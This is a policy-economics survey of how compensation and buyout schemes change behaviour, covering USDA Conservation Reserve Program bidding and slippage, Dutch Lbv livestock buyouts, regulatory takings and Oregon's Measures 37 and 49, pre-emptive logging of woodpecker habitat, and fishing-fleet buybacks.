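| Round | Bids exactly at the ceiling | Bids within $5 of it, above or below | Average rent per acre | Soil saved per acre each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1986 | 3% | 16% | $42.06 | 26 tons |
| May 1986 | 15% | 53% | $44.05 | 27 tons |
| August 1986 | 41% | 82% | $46.96 | 25 tons |
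| February 1987 | 42% | 86% | $51.19 | 19 tons |
| July 1987 | 63% | 92% | $48.03 | 17 tons |

The rent USDA paid per ton of soil saved rose from about $1.62 to $2.83, partly because of how farmers bid and partly because the programme was taking in less erodible land. But nearly two-thirds of farmers are very unlikely to have independently wanted exactly the maximum rent, since they differ in their costs, their soil and how much they want to work.

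A known ceiling costs little if it is close to local rents, but in many parts of the country USDA had set it at two to three times those rents. In Floyd County, Texas, land rented for about $15 an acre and the ceiling was $40. GAO estimated that USDA was overpaying by as much as $296 million a year on 17 million acres in the mountain and plains states, or about a fifth of the programme's annual rent. GAO compared the average rent USDA paid, $42.47 an acre, with the $25.09 it would have paid if it had started at 75% of local rents and raised the ceiling in steps until it had the same acreage.

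That estimate is uncertain because it assumes that plains farmers would have responded to each step as farmers elsewhere did, and that they would have signed up as soon as the ceiling reached a price they would accept. A farmer who sees the ceiling rise every round has good reason to wait for the next one, unlike a power company in an auction with a falling ceiling. GAO acknowledged that it could not measure the actual overpayment, because nobody knows what the farmers would have bid without knowing the ceilings.

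The USDA agency that ran the programme rejected the criticism, while the department's own economists agreed with GAO. Officials had chosen the system partly because it was easy to run, and Congress had given them acreage targets to meet. The high ceilings did help them meet those targets. Farmers enrolled 49% of the available land where the ceiling was more than double the local rent, but only 13% where it was no higher than the local rent. GAO preferred to limit the acres or money in each round, or to rank bids by the soil they would save, so that there would be no fixed ceiling for farmers to discover.

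Congress instead tried a legal limit, prohibiting new contracts from 1988 above the prevailing local rent for comparable land. USDA then told its county offices to add allowances for future inflation, planting and maintaining the grass, economic trends and "other" effects on land values. Neither headquarters nor county officials could tell GAO what belonged under "other". With these allowances, the county offices in effect inflated the claims on the farmers' behalf, and USDA kept paying rents two to three times the local level.

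Two bonuses in the same programme show how much a payment's effect depends on its conditions. To get more trees planted, USDA raised the ceiling by $5 an acre in five southeastern states, but it paid the extra money to everyone who enrolled there, whether or not they planted trees. The share of land planted with trees fell in the next round, and the bonus will have cost about $30 million over ten years on land without trees. USDA also offered a one-time bonus of $2 a bushel, which it paid only for retiring corn land. Farmers enrolled 1.74 million acres of corn land in that round. From a survey of recipients, GAO estimated that only about 304,000 of those acres would have been enrolled without the bonus. Another 201,000 acres or so came from farmers who offered corn land instead of land under other crops to collect the bonus. GAO still judged the corn bonus a success, because an acre of corn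 cost the government more in price support than an acre of any other crop.

### Slippage, and the dispute over 20 acres

A farmer can honestly retire one field and still plough another. Economists call it slippage when the new field cancels part of the reduction the government paid for. It can happen on the same farm, when the owner uses a tractor and spare hours to plough old pasture. It can also happen hundreds of miles away, because idling enough wheat land raises the price of wheat, and land that was barely worth grazing becomes worth planting.

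Wu (2000), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, estimated that farmers brought 20 acres of other land into cultivation for every 100 acres retired in the central United States. The new cropland cancelled 9% of the programme's reduction in water erosion and 14% of its reduction in wind erosion. Both figures are below 20%, which suggests that the newly ploughed land was less prone to erosion than the retired land.

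The estimate relies on comparing places with more and less CRP land. Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation*, replicated Wu's result but argued that it might be a statistical artefact. An earlier version of the paper, *Slippage or Spurious Correlation* (Bucholtz and Roberts, 2002), explains how. Most CRP land is poorer than average, and poor land tends to move in and out of cultivation anyway because it is barely profitable. A county with thin soil will therefore have more CRP contracts and more newly ploughed land than a county with deep soil, even if the contracts caused none of the ploughing.

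Roberts and Bucholtz also argued that Wu's data could not reveal slippage caused by higher crop prices. A rise in the price of wheat affects every wheat county, including those with no CRP land, so a comparison between counties will largely miss its effect. If higher prices do cause slippage, Wu's method largely leaves it out, and a study that found no slippage in similar data wouldn't show that there was none.

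Wu (2005), in a reply under the original title, rejected the critics' central point. Wu argued that the programme's rules and the data were inconsistent with their account of why enrolment varied between regions, and that a statistical test gave no reason to think hidden causes had distorted the estimate. The test needs a variable that affects enrolment but has no separate effect on ploughing, and Wu used the land's erodibility. Roberts and Bucholtz (2006) replied that a test based on erodibility is uninformative. If erodible land is also marginal land, it will go in and out of crops for reasons unrelated to the programme, and the test will be subject to the same distortion it was meant to detect.

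The critics have the stronger argument about method, but the size of the effect is still uncertain, and an estimate of zero is no safer than one of 20%. Fleming (2010), who used satellite images, complained that the two sides had raised more questions than they had clarified. Carey, in *The Relevance of Offsetting Policy Effects*, gave a wide range, 8% to 23%, for the slippage caused by higher wheat prices alone.

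Farm records offer a more direct test, because they can follow the same farm before and after it enrols. *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program* used the US Agricultural Census and found that the average farmer who enrolled only part of a farm converted 25% of the farm's uncultivated land to crops as a result. This figure is close to Wu's but not comparable with it, because it is a share of the farm's uncultivated land rather than of the land retired. A farmer who retired 100 acres would plough 10 acres of pasture if they owned 40, and 50 if they owned 200. The finding supports the simplest form of slippage, in which farmers replace retired fields with their own grassland.

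Some slippage probably occurred, but nobody has established how much. Wu's figure was still being cited after the dispute. *Conservation, the Farm Bill, and US Agri-Environmental Policy*, a 2014 survey of farm policy in *Choices*, reported that econometric studies had found slippage of 20 acres per 100.

The CRP also left open what would happen when a contract ended. GAO's *Conservation Reserve Program*, a follow-up from 1993, put the cost of idling 36.5 million acres at more than $19 billion and called the benefits temporary, because farmers could go back to growing crops after ten years. Jacobson (2013) found that enrolment in the programme made some land 22–27% more likely to be farmed afterwards.

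### Buying out Dutch livestock farms

The Dutch government wanted closures to be permanent. Ammonia from manure settles as nitrogen on heaths, bogs and woods, where too much damages the vegetation. Farming causes about half of the country's nitrogen deposition, according to the national auditor's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2025). In January 2025 a court in The Hague ruled that the state was acting unlawfully by failing to stop the decline of protected nature in time.

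Two voluntary schemes opened on 3 July 2023. The Lbv was for dairy, pig and poultry farms whose nitrogen deposition on protected natural areas exceeded a threshold set for each area. The Lbv-plus was for the heaviest polluters, which deposited more than 2,500 moles (about 35 kilograms) of nitrogen a year, and it also admitted veal calf farms. The Lbv pays 100% of the lost value of the farm's production capacity and the Lbv-plus pays 120%. Farmers also receive money for their production rights, the tradable permits they need to keep dairy cows, pigs or poultry.

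The conditions are much stricter than the CRP's. A dairy farmer has to give up at least 95% of the production rights needed for the average number of animals held in 2021, and a pig or poultry farmer at least 80%. The government then cancels these rights. It buys no more rights than the 2021 herd required, so a farmer could not sell more by filling the barns in 2023. Farmers could have enlarged their herds in 2021 in anticipation, because the government had announced the Lbv in April 2020. But they would generally have had to obtain the extra rights from other farmers, so the national total would not have grown.

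*Rapportage potentiële opbrengsten LBV-regelingen* (2026), a report by RVO, the agency that runs the schemes, describes how the state pays farmers in stages. Farmers receive 20% after signing the contract and another 60% once the animals and manure are gone and they have applied to have their permits withdrawn or changed. To collect the rest, they must demolish the production capacity and have the nature permit withdrawn or replaced within 28 months. They can keep up to 15% of their former emissions for another business on the site. An earlier buyout of pig farms had looser supervision, and the Algemene Rekenkamer found that the government now checks more carefully whether applicants meet the conditions.

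Finally, participants may not keep livestock on the old site again or start with the same kind of animal anywhere else in the Netherlands or the European Union. They may keep a different kind of animal at another site. Some have done so, according to *Doeltreffendheid en doelmatigheid van geselecteerde stikstofbronmaatregelen* (van der Werf, Splinter and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by two Dutch research institutes. A few others have stopped farming in the Netherlands and continued abroad.

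Cancelling a farmer's production rights lowers the number of pigs the whole country can keep. If the government only banned the farmer from restarting, a neighbour could buy the rights and keep just as many pigs. Veal farms need no production rights, so the ban stops the farmer who took the money but leaves other veal farmers free to expand. RVO counted about 91,000 veal calves on farms in the Lbv-plus.

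The ban also discourages farmers from joining the schemes. A farmer who sells to another farmer instead can see the business carry on, and rising prices for production rights, milk, meat and eggs have made such sales more attractive since the schemes opened. The owners of profitable farms are therefore the most likely to refuse a buyout, and theirs are the farms that would pollute for longest without one.

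### Applications, closures and money

By 12 January 2026 the two schemes had 960 live applications, which RVO had approved and the farmers had not withdrawn. Only 51 farms had completed every step. About 71% of applicants approved for the Lbv and 65% of those approved for the Lbv-plus were still taking part, and more may leave. A smaller scheme for goats, rabbits, ducks and other animals had 56 live applications.

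| | Participants expected at the design stage | Range expected by van der Werf and colleagues | Fully completed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbv | 300 | 235–457 | 6 |
| Lbv-plus | 600 | 377–588 | 45 |

More farmers apply to close than actually do, because signing up is an easy way to keep the option open. The advisers who guide farmers through the process told those in doubt to sign and set the first payment aside until they had decided. In the earlier pig scheme, too, the government approved 424 applications, according to Pig Business' *Algemene Rekenkamer*, but 277 farms took part in the end.

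If every live applicant closed, ammonia emissions from barns would fall by 3.3 kilotonnes a year, based on 2021 levels. That is about 3% of the 110 kilotonnes that Dutch farming emitted in 2022, which includes emissions from manure spread on fields. The farms were chosen for their location, though, and a tonne of ammonia released next to a bog harms it more than a tonne released far away.

The cost is harder to determine. The agriculture ministry's spending on farming and horticulture rose from €242 million in 2023 to €943 million in 2024, and the Algemene Rekenkamer attributes the increase to livestock subsidies such as the Lbv and Lbv-plus. Van der Werf and colleagues could not fully divide the available costs between the schemes and concluded that costs and effects could not be meaningfully compared.

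The auditors calculated that the Lbv-plus could cut more than five times as much nitrogen deposition per euro as the Lbv, because it closes farms that do more damage. The share of farmers willing to close was also three times as high under the Lbv-plus, mainly because it paid better. The auditors recommended that future schemes concentrate on the heaviest polluters. But if farmers come to expect such offers, a farm just above the 2,500-mole threshold has a reason not to cut its pollution.

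There is little sign so far that anyone built or expanded a farm to be bought out, although a scheme that pays 120% of a barn's value could in principle reward a farmer for building one. Participating farms were no larger than other eligible farms, and their barns were no newer. This is weak evidence because it compares participants only with others who could also have applied. The 2021 reference year and the limited supply of production rights would also tend to discourage building for a buyout.

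### Farmers who would have quit anyway, and farmers who waited

Dutch livestock farms have been disappearing for decades, so some of these farms would have closed without a subsidy. Van der Werf and colleagues interviewed 13 of the advisers, who together had worked with more than 300 farmers. In the advisers' experience, the largest group of participants were mostly older farmers, often without a successor, who stopped at most a few years earlier than planned. The next largest group was far from retirement and had relatively modern farms, which another farmer would probably have taken over.

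Even an early retirement can have a lasting effect here, because most of the farmer's production rights would otherwise stay in use. When a farmer sells rights outside the family, the government cancels a percentage without paying and the buyer keeps the rest. Suppose a dairy farmer with 1,000 rights had planned to sell them all in 2023, when the percentage was 10. The government would have cancelled 100 rights and the buyer would have used the other 900. If the farmer instead joins the Lbv and gives up 950 rights, the government pays for all 950, but only 850 of those cancellations are additional. At the 30% rate that has applied since January 2025, the number falls to 650.

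Because of the long gap between announcement and opening, a farmer who wanted to quit in 2021 had reason to keep the cows until the Lbv opened in 2023. Late in 2022 it became clear that the heaviest polluters would get an even better offer, which gave them more reason to wait. Because of this persistence effect, Van der Werf and colleagues expected fewer closures among eligible farms than among ineligible ones during this period. They consider the delay likely but don't report how many farmers delayed.

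They tried to measure the overall effect by matching each eligible farm with a similar one that did not qualify. The matching used data from a year before the announcement, which keeps early reactions to the scheme out of the baseline. Emissions fell further on eligible farms than on their matches in both the Lbv and the Lbv-plus, so they call the two schemes "at least somewhat effective". The result is provisional because many farms had not yet closed, the 2025 emissions data were not final, and some eligible farms had no good match. They could not show any additional reduction for the smaller scheme.

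Holding out for a better scheme seems to have been uncommon. Eight experts at a workshop in July 2025 said that farmers saw little competition between the schemes because most qualified for only one. One adviser described farmers who had negotiated with their province over a local buyout, reserved the right to switch to a better scheme, and switched when the Lbv-plus became available. The adviser thought that very few had done this. All of this evidence is second-hand, and a farmer holding out for more money has no reason to tell an adviser hired by the government.

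More farmers may wait for a later offer as the government offers more buyouts. The pig scheme opened in 2019, the Lbv and Lbv-plus followed in 2023, and in January 2026 the minister published a draft of another national buyout for consultation, according to Tweede Kamer's *Toekomst veehouderij* (2026). Farmers who turned down the first offers have so far lost little, while those who closed without a subsidy in 2022 missed the chance to be paid for it a year later.

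## Landowners facing limits on building and logging, with and without compensation

Landowners can't refuse a rule against building or logging, whereas Dutch farmers could turn down the government's offer and keep farming. The argument is therefore over whether the government owes landowners anything for imposing the rule. Full compensation encourages them to build things that the government may soon have to remove, but paying nothing can encourage them to build or log before the rule applies to them.

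### When a rule counts as a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, for example when it demolishes a house to build a road. Since 1922 the Supreme Court has held that a regulation can also be a taking if it goes "too far", even though the owner keeps the property.

Landowners have the clearest claim to compensation when a rule destroys all of their land's value. In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state barred him from building homes on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government must pay when its rule removes all economically beneficial use of land, however good the reason for the rule. It made an exception for uses that the state's property and nuisance law already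 prohibited, because the owner never had a right to them.

When a rule leaves land with some value, as most do, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. Courts are more likely to require compensation for a physical invasion than for a rule that spreads benefits and burdens across a community. In *Penn Central*, New York had refused to allow an office tower of more than 50 storeys above Grand Central Terminal. The station's owner lost, largely because it could still run the station at a reasonable return and transfer some of its building rights to nearby sites.

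Owners usually lose under the *Penn Central* test, so most regulation in the United States goes uncompensated. An AI company that called a stop order a taking might also lose. Because courts give weight to the money an owner has invested, an owner who sees a rule coming can strengthen a later claim by starting to spend.

### Why full compensation leads to overbuilding

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) found in *The Taking of Land* that if the government's decision to take a site doesn't depend on how the owner has used it, paying the owner nothing is efficient and paying full compensation is not.

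Suppose a building costs 100 and would be worth 150, but there is a 50% chance that the government will take the site for a road and demolish the building. Its expected value to society is 75, so building it wastes 25 on average. An owner who would get no compensation also expects 75, and doesn't build. An owner who would be compensated at full market value gets 150 whether or not the road comes, so they build and gain 50. Taxpayers pay 75 on average, which equals the owner's gain of 50 plus the 25 wasted.

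In this example, building makes sense for society only if the chance of a taking is below one third. An owner who expected full compensation would build even if the chance were 99%, because the payment would cover the value of everything the road destroys.

Owners overbuild because building raises the payment. Suppose the government instead pays a fixed 60 for the site if the road comes, whether or not there is a building on it. The building still costs 100 and adds only 75, so the owner leaves the site empty. A government can therefore compensate owners without encouraging them to build, as long as building doesn't raise the payment.

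The result changes when owners can influence the government's choice of site. Blume and colleagues found that in this case neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient. Suppose planners avoid expensive buildings, so that building on the site cuts the chance of a taking from 50% to 20%. An uncompensated owner's expected return then rises to 120, and the owner builds partly to get the road put on someone else's land.

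Later economists have disputed how general the overbuilding result is. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, built a model in which owners invest efficiently regardless of the compensation rule. In that model, the landowners themselves authorize how much land the government acquires. This assumption could fit a small town voting on a park, but it is a poor match for a regulator that stops a few firms and makes everyone else pay the compensation.

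Another objection is that a government will regulate too freely if it doesn't have to pay. Suppose a ban on building in a field gives a town a view worth 30 and costs the field's owner 80. A council that owes the owner nothing may consider only the 30 and impose the ban, whereas a council that had to pay 80 would probably leave the field alone. The worry is reasonable, but it assumes that councils respond more to costs in their budgets than to complaints from voters. Compulsory payment can also prevent worthwhile bans. If the view were worth 100, the ban would be a good idea, but a council without 80 to spend would have to drop it.

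### Oregon's Measure 37

Oregon had restricted building on farmland and forests since 1973 to limit sprawl. In November 2004, 61% of voters approved Measure 37, a statewide law that entitled owners to compensation if a land-use rule adopted after they acquired their property had reduced its value. The government could waive the rule instead of paying. The measure covered existing rules as well as new ones, so someone who had bought a farm in 1970 could claim compensation for rules dating back to 1973.

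Oregon's Measure 37 provided no money for compensation. If a government neither paid nor lifted the rule within 180 days of a demand, the owner could sue for the compensation and legal fees. By 4 December 2006, the deadline for claims over past decisions, owners had filed claims for more than 7,500 properties covering over 750,000 acres (Martin, Merrick and colleagues, *What is Driving Measure 37 Claims in Oregon?*, 2007). The state government alone received 6,857 claims totaling more than $17 billion (Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development, *Ballot Measures 37 (2004) and 49 (2007) Outcomes and Effects*, 2011). That is about $2.5 million per claim, although the amounts are the claimants' own estimates and some owners filed more than once for the same property.

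Many of these claims came late. Madera (2006), in *Oregon's Property Rights Law Is Being Tested By Landowners*, reported 2,755 claims on 150,455 acres as of July, or about 55 acres per claim. Claims filed between July and the December deadline averaged about 126 acres. Sheila Martin, who managed the claims database at Portland State University, told Oregon Business that the late surge was no surprise, since many of the timber companies that had supported the measure had not yet filed. One of them, Stimson Lumber, claimed more than 35,000 acres in a single county.

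Cautious owners had a good reason to wait, because a trial judge struck the measure down in October 2005 and the state's supreme court reinstated it only in February 2006. The rush to file before the deadline therefore doesn't prove that the claims were inflated. But filing also preserved owners' chance at a valuable right, even if they had no immediate plans to build.

Governments almost never paid claims under Measure 37. By early 2007 Martin and colleagues knew of only one cash award, and the claimants were so unhappy with it that they withdrew and filed again for more development and more money. Governments mostly waived the rules instead, because they had no fund for compensation and risked large legal bills if they refused, so in practice the measure mainly exempted individual owners from planning law.

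Because a claim depended on when the owner had acquired the land, nobody could buy a restricted farm cheaply and then demand compensation for the restriction. Existing owners could still ask for far more development than they would ever have carried out and overstate what they had lost.

### The value of being the only exception

Most local governments measured an owner's loss by estimating how much more the property would sell for if it alone were exempt from the rule. William Jaeger, an economist at Oregon State University, argued that this was the wrong measure. His paper *The effects of land-use regulations on property values* distinguishes the effect of applying a rule to many parcels from the value of exempting one. Applying the rule widely can raise or lower property values, while an exemption from a rule that stops an owner from doing something profitable is nearly always valuable.

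Suppose farmland near a city is worth $10,000 an acre when anyone may build on it. The state then bans building on most of it, and a restricted acre falls to $8,000, costing its owner $2,000. The land that can still be built on is now scarce and sells for $50,000 an acre. An appraiser who asks what a restricted acre would fetch with a waiver will therefore put the loss at $42,000, or 21 times the true figure. That estimate includes the profit from being the only owner exempted. If every owner received a waiver, buildable land would no longer be scarce and its price would drop back towards $10,000.

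A rule can even raise the value of the land it restricts, for instance by keeping gravel pits and junk yards away. A waiver for one owner raises that land's value further, because the owner can sell a house surrounded by fields that nobody else may build on. "An individual waiver is like a monopoly," Jaeger told Oregon State University's news service.

The alternative is to compare the property's value before the rule, adjusted for inflation, with its value afterwards. Portland's regional government, Metro, used this method and had denied all seven claims it evaluated, while local governments that looked at single exemptions had approved almost all of theirs. *Three Methods for Evaluating Measure 37 Claims* (Jaeger, 2007) tests both methods on 12 hypothetical scenarios in which the rule lowered, raised or did not change the land's value. The before-and-after method gave the right answer in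 nine scenarios. The single-exemption method approved all 12 claims and was right in four.

Those scores depend on which scenarios Jaeger chose, and are weak evidence of how often each error occurred in Oregon. A method that approves every claim can't test whether any of them is valid, but the before-and-after method has a weakness too. If land prices rise for other reasons, the increase can hide a real loss, and an owner who deserved compensation will get nothing. Jaeger suggests comparing prices shortly before and shortly after the rule takes effect, which leaves less time for other factors to change prices.

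Jaeger also describes how a government can drive up its own compensation bill. Suppose it condemns 1,000 houses one after another, starting when a house is worth $300,000. As housing becomes scarce, the price of the remaining houses rises to $600,000, so the last owner receives twice as much as the first for a similar house. Jaeger considers this unfair because the government's own purchases raised the price. Late sellers in any large buyout could benefit in the same way, so owners who expect this have a reason to hold out.

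Measure 37 likewise let owners profit from scarcity that the government's own rules had created, though they usually received the inflated value as a waiver allowing them to build, not as cash. MacLaren argues that these waivers were windfalls that exceeded any real loss and came at the neighbours' expense. In *Efficient Compensation for Regulatory Takings and Oregon's Measure 37*, Schieffer (2007) modelled a government choosing the rule and an owner choosing how to invest, and concluded that the measure was not efficient under reasonable assumptions.

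### What Measure 49 changed

In 2007 Oregon voters replaced most of these rights with Measure 49. It let eligible owners build up to three homes without proving any loss. Owners who wanted up to ten had to submit an appraisal of what the property was worth one year before the rule, and show that the rule had cost them at least as much as the new homes would be worth. No owner could receive more than 20 home sites across the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2007) explained that existing claimants could seek relief only under Measure 49.

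The Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development compared what owners sought under Measure 37 with what the same group of claims received under Measure 49.

| County | Claims | Homes sought or waived under Measure 37 | Median per claim | Homes authorized under Measure 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clackamas | 807 | 14,451 | 7 | 1,145 |
| Washington | 431 | 5,409 | 4 | 593 |
| Hood River | 148 | 8,746 | 10 | 163 |
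| Jackson | 309 | 9,818 | 5 | 434 |

Across the four counties, owners received about 6% of the homes they had sought. A few very large claims account for much of the difference, including one for 3,000 homes in Jackson County. Most owners had asked for far less, and many were elderly people who had held their land since before 1975. The department says some claimants may not have meant to build everything they requested. Some exaggeration seems likely, but we can't tell from the figures how much, because many owners might have built or sold those subdivisions if the law had let them.

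Oregon had authorized 6,131 new homes by December 2010, and it approved 78% of the claims it decided under Measure 49. Of the claims it denied, 72% failed because the owner could not lawfully have built the requested homes on the day they acquired the land. Someone who had sold a property and later bought it back had to use the later date, even if the family had farmed there for generations. The rule is harsh in some cases, but the state can check the date on a deed much more easily than an estimate of lost profit.

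Measure 49 kept a right to compensation for new rules that restrict homes, farming or forestry and reduce a property's value. By January 2011 the department had received no valid new claims, but it reported that the prospect of claims had already influenced some proposals for new rules. That fits the argument that governments regulate more cautiously when they have to pay, although it doesn't show whether the original proposals were bad.

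### Logging before the woodpecker arrives

The Endangered Species Act does not compensate landowners for the limits it puts on them. It forbids them to harm an endangered animal, and in 1995 the Supreme Court upheld a reading of "harm" that includes damaging the animal's habitat. The restriction applies only where the animal lives, so an owner may legally cut down a forest that would suit a protected bird if none lives there yet.

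The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in southern pines more than 70 years old and feeds in pines as young as 30. Guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, cite estimates that one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. They also quote a 1996 guide in which the National Association of Home Builders told developers that the surest protection was a "scorched earth" method of keeping land unfit for protected species.

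In their model, an owner can cut the trees now or wait until they reach the best age. Cutting early costs *C*. If the owner waits, woodpeckers arrive with probability *g*, and officials detect them with probability *d*. The owner then loses the timber, worth *B*, and keeps only a smaller income *A* from uses the birds can tolerate, such as quail hunting. Cutting early pays if

*gd*(*B* − *A*) > *C*

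Suppose the timber is worth 100, the land would earn 20 from other uses if logging were restricted, and cutting early costs 10. The owner will cut early if the chance of a restriction is more than 12.5%. If the government promised to make up the lost 80, the owner would have no reason to cut early, however likely the restriction was.

To test this, Lueck and Michael used US Forest Service surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, done in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners logged 385 of the plots between the two surveys. The researchers counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, assuming that woodpeckers were more likely to move onto a plot with more colonies nearby. They allowed for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the site and whether the owner was a timber firm.

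A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut during the period if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171, the average for plots in the five counties where the birds were most common. Owners in those counties also cut their trees about three years younger than owners in areas with few colonies. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably cut much earlier, rather than all of them cutting slightly earlier. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner who became famous for fighting the wildlife agency, shortened his cycle from 80 years to 40.

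From these differences, they estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres of mature pine to avoid restrictions. This is at most 1.6% of the suitable private forest in the region, but under ideal conditions it could have housed 25 to 76 colonies. For the Sandhills, the birds' main stronghold in the state, the estimate is 21 to 67 colonies. Private land there had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

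The evidence has weaknesses. In a one-sided test, the effect was statistically significant for colonies within 10 and 15 miles, but not for those within 5 miles. Lueck and Michael suggest that restrictions already prevented some owners very close to colonies from cutting, which would hide the effect. The comparison is also largely between the Sandhills and other places, which may differ in their distance to sawmills, and the researchers had no data on that distance. An earlier analysis, Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found the response among timber companies but not among other private owners.

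The act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting their pines. Lueck and Michael could not measure how much habitat this saved, so they could not say whether the species gained or lost overall. *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls four such studies powerful evidence that the act may be endangering species on private land. The woodpecker data do not support a claim that strong, though early cutting clearly makes the act less effective.

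Landowners have reacted similarly to other announcements. List, Margolis and Osgood found in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (2006) that landowners developed their land roughly a year sooner after officials published a map of protected habitat. When wildlife officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat, owners started cutting down mature pines, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). After North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, owners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months. Refusing to pay can therefore bring the harm forward, especially when a regulator announces a restriction long before it can enforce it.

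### Safe Harbor agreements

In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service began offering Safe Harbor agreements, which limit landowners' duty to protect woodpeckers but pay them no compensation. Surveyors count the woodpeckers already on the land, and the owner promises to maintain at least that number. If more birds move in, the owner may later remove the trees those birds use without penalty, but must give 60 days' written notice so that officials can try to relocate the birds, according to News From The States.

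Under the agreement, new woodpeckers no longer lead to new restrictions, so the probability *gd* in Lueck and Michael's model falls to zero for owners whose land has no birds, and they can let their pines grow old. Owners gain nothing by inflating the count, because a higher baseline brings more duties and no money. An owner might want to lower the count before the survey, but killing the birds or cutting down the trees they live in is already illegal.

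Lueck and Michael (2004) repeated the analysis with data from the 1990s and found little evidence of early cutting. This is what one would expect if owners had been reacting to the cost of the rule. However, Safe Harbor may not fully explain the change, because in 1992 the wildlife agency had drafted new guidelines that roughly halved the acreage owners had to protect. The result from the 1980s may also have partly reflected other differences between the Sandhills and the rest of the region.

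Under Safe Harbor, an owner can still cut down all the woodpecker habitat above the baseline once the timber is valuable enough. The program also depends on a credible threat of regulation. News From The States reports that a proposal to stop counting habitat destruction as harm could make the agreements ineffective, because owners who are free to cut their trees would have no reason to sign.

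## Fishing boats and rival firms: buyouts that attract new entrants

A fishing-boat owner who expects the government to buy up boats can order another one, whereas a landowner who expects a restriction without compensation can cut down the trees before it takes effect.

### Why governments buy boats

Fish in the sea belong to nobody until someone catches them, so every crew has a reason to catch as many as it can before the others do. A regulator can cap the total catch, but Munro and Clark's *Fishing Capacity and Resource Management Objectives* explains that surplus boats can still accumulate unless the regulator also controls the size of the fleet. The surplus wastes money. It also threatens the cap, because crews who can't cover their costs are more likely to cheat or to lobby for a bigger catch.

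In a buyback, the government pays owners to give up their boats, fishing licences or both. According to GAO's *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), the US government had provided $140 million for buybacks since 1995, and proposals for more than $250 million more were pending. Some of the money was meant as disaster relief for fishing communities. Matteo Milazzo, who studied fishing subsidies for the World Bank, treated buybacks as a prime example of a subsidy that helps conservation.

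### When owners see the money coming

Clark, Munro and Sumaila argue in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (2005) that buybacks will generally harm both the fish and the economy if owners come to expect them. Munro and Sumaila had already published a worked example in *The impact of subsidies upon fisheries management and sustainability* (2002). In it, the regulator allows a catch of 10,000 tonnes a year. Each boat lands a tonne a day for up to 200 days, so 50 boats are enough. A tonne sells for $1,000 and costs $500 to catch, so the fleet earns $5 million a year before the cost of the boats. At 10% interest, that income is worth $55 million if it lasts forever. A boat costs $500,000, never wears out and has no resale value.

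If anyone may join, people keep buying boats until there are 110, when an equal share of the $55 million only just covers the price of a boat. The fleet now catches its limit in 91 days, and the $30 million spent on the 60 surplus boats is wasted.

In year ten the government unexpectedly announces that it will cut the fleet to 50 boats and let nobody else in. Each remaining boat will then earn a fiftieth of the $55 million, or $1.1 million, so no owner will sell for less than that. The government buys 60 boats for $66 million. Every owner, whether selling or staying, gains $600,000.

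Now suppose that owners knew about the buyback from the start. Someone who buys a boat for $500,000 will have either $1.1 million in cash or a boat worth as much ten years later. At 10% interest, $1.1 million in ten years is worth about $424,000 today, so the boat really costs only $76,000. Ten years of fishing have to earn back just that much, and people keep buying boats until the profit per boat falls that low. By then there are about 471 of them. (Munro and Sumaila give 476, because of a small slip in the arithmetic.)

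| What owners expect when they buy | Boats | Days needed to catch the limit | Spent on surplus boats | Cost of buying out the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buyback | 110 | 91 | $30 million | $66 million |
| A buyback is as likely as not | 158 | 63 | $54 million | $119 million |
| A buyback is certain | 471 | 21 | $210 million | $463 million |

Munro and Sumaila calculate only the two extremes, and the middle row applies their figures to owners who are unsure. A 50% chance of a buyback adds 48 boats, while certainty adds 361, so the effect is large only when owners are nearly certain. Real owners seldom are, and Munro and Sumaila acknowledge that perfect foresight is an exaggeration. The offer would also be lower in practice, because boats usually return to a fishery after a buyback and the remaining licences are then worth less than $1.1 million.

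When the buyback is certain, the fishery earns $55 million and spends about $235 million on boats, a loss of roughly $180 million. (Munro and Sumaila put the loss at $158 million, but they leave out the cost of the 50 boats the fishery needs.) Without a buyback, it would have broken even. The owners don't get rich, because boats keep arriving until the last one only just pays for itself, so the taxpayer bears the loss. An official who counted boats before and after the buyback would still judge it a success, because it removed 421 boats and left the fleet at the right size.

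All of this depends on people being free to add boats before the buyback. If the regulator had stopped issuing licences at 110, nobody could have bought a 111th boat in the hope of selling it to the government.

### Why a surprise works only once

Even the surprise buyback recovers none of the $30 million that owners wasted on surplus boats, because that money is a sunk cost. It takes pressure off the fish, but it makes the owners better off only at the taxpayer's expense. The only way to avoid the waste is to stop people from buying surplus boats, which a government could try to do by promising never to hold a buyback, or never to hold another one.

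Owners have good reason to doubt such a promise. Before people invest, the government wants them to believe that no buyback is coming. But owners can foresee that ten years later, when the boats exist, crews are struggling and the fish are under pressure, a buyback will look like the easiest solution. Economists call this a time-consistency problem, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

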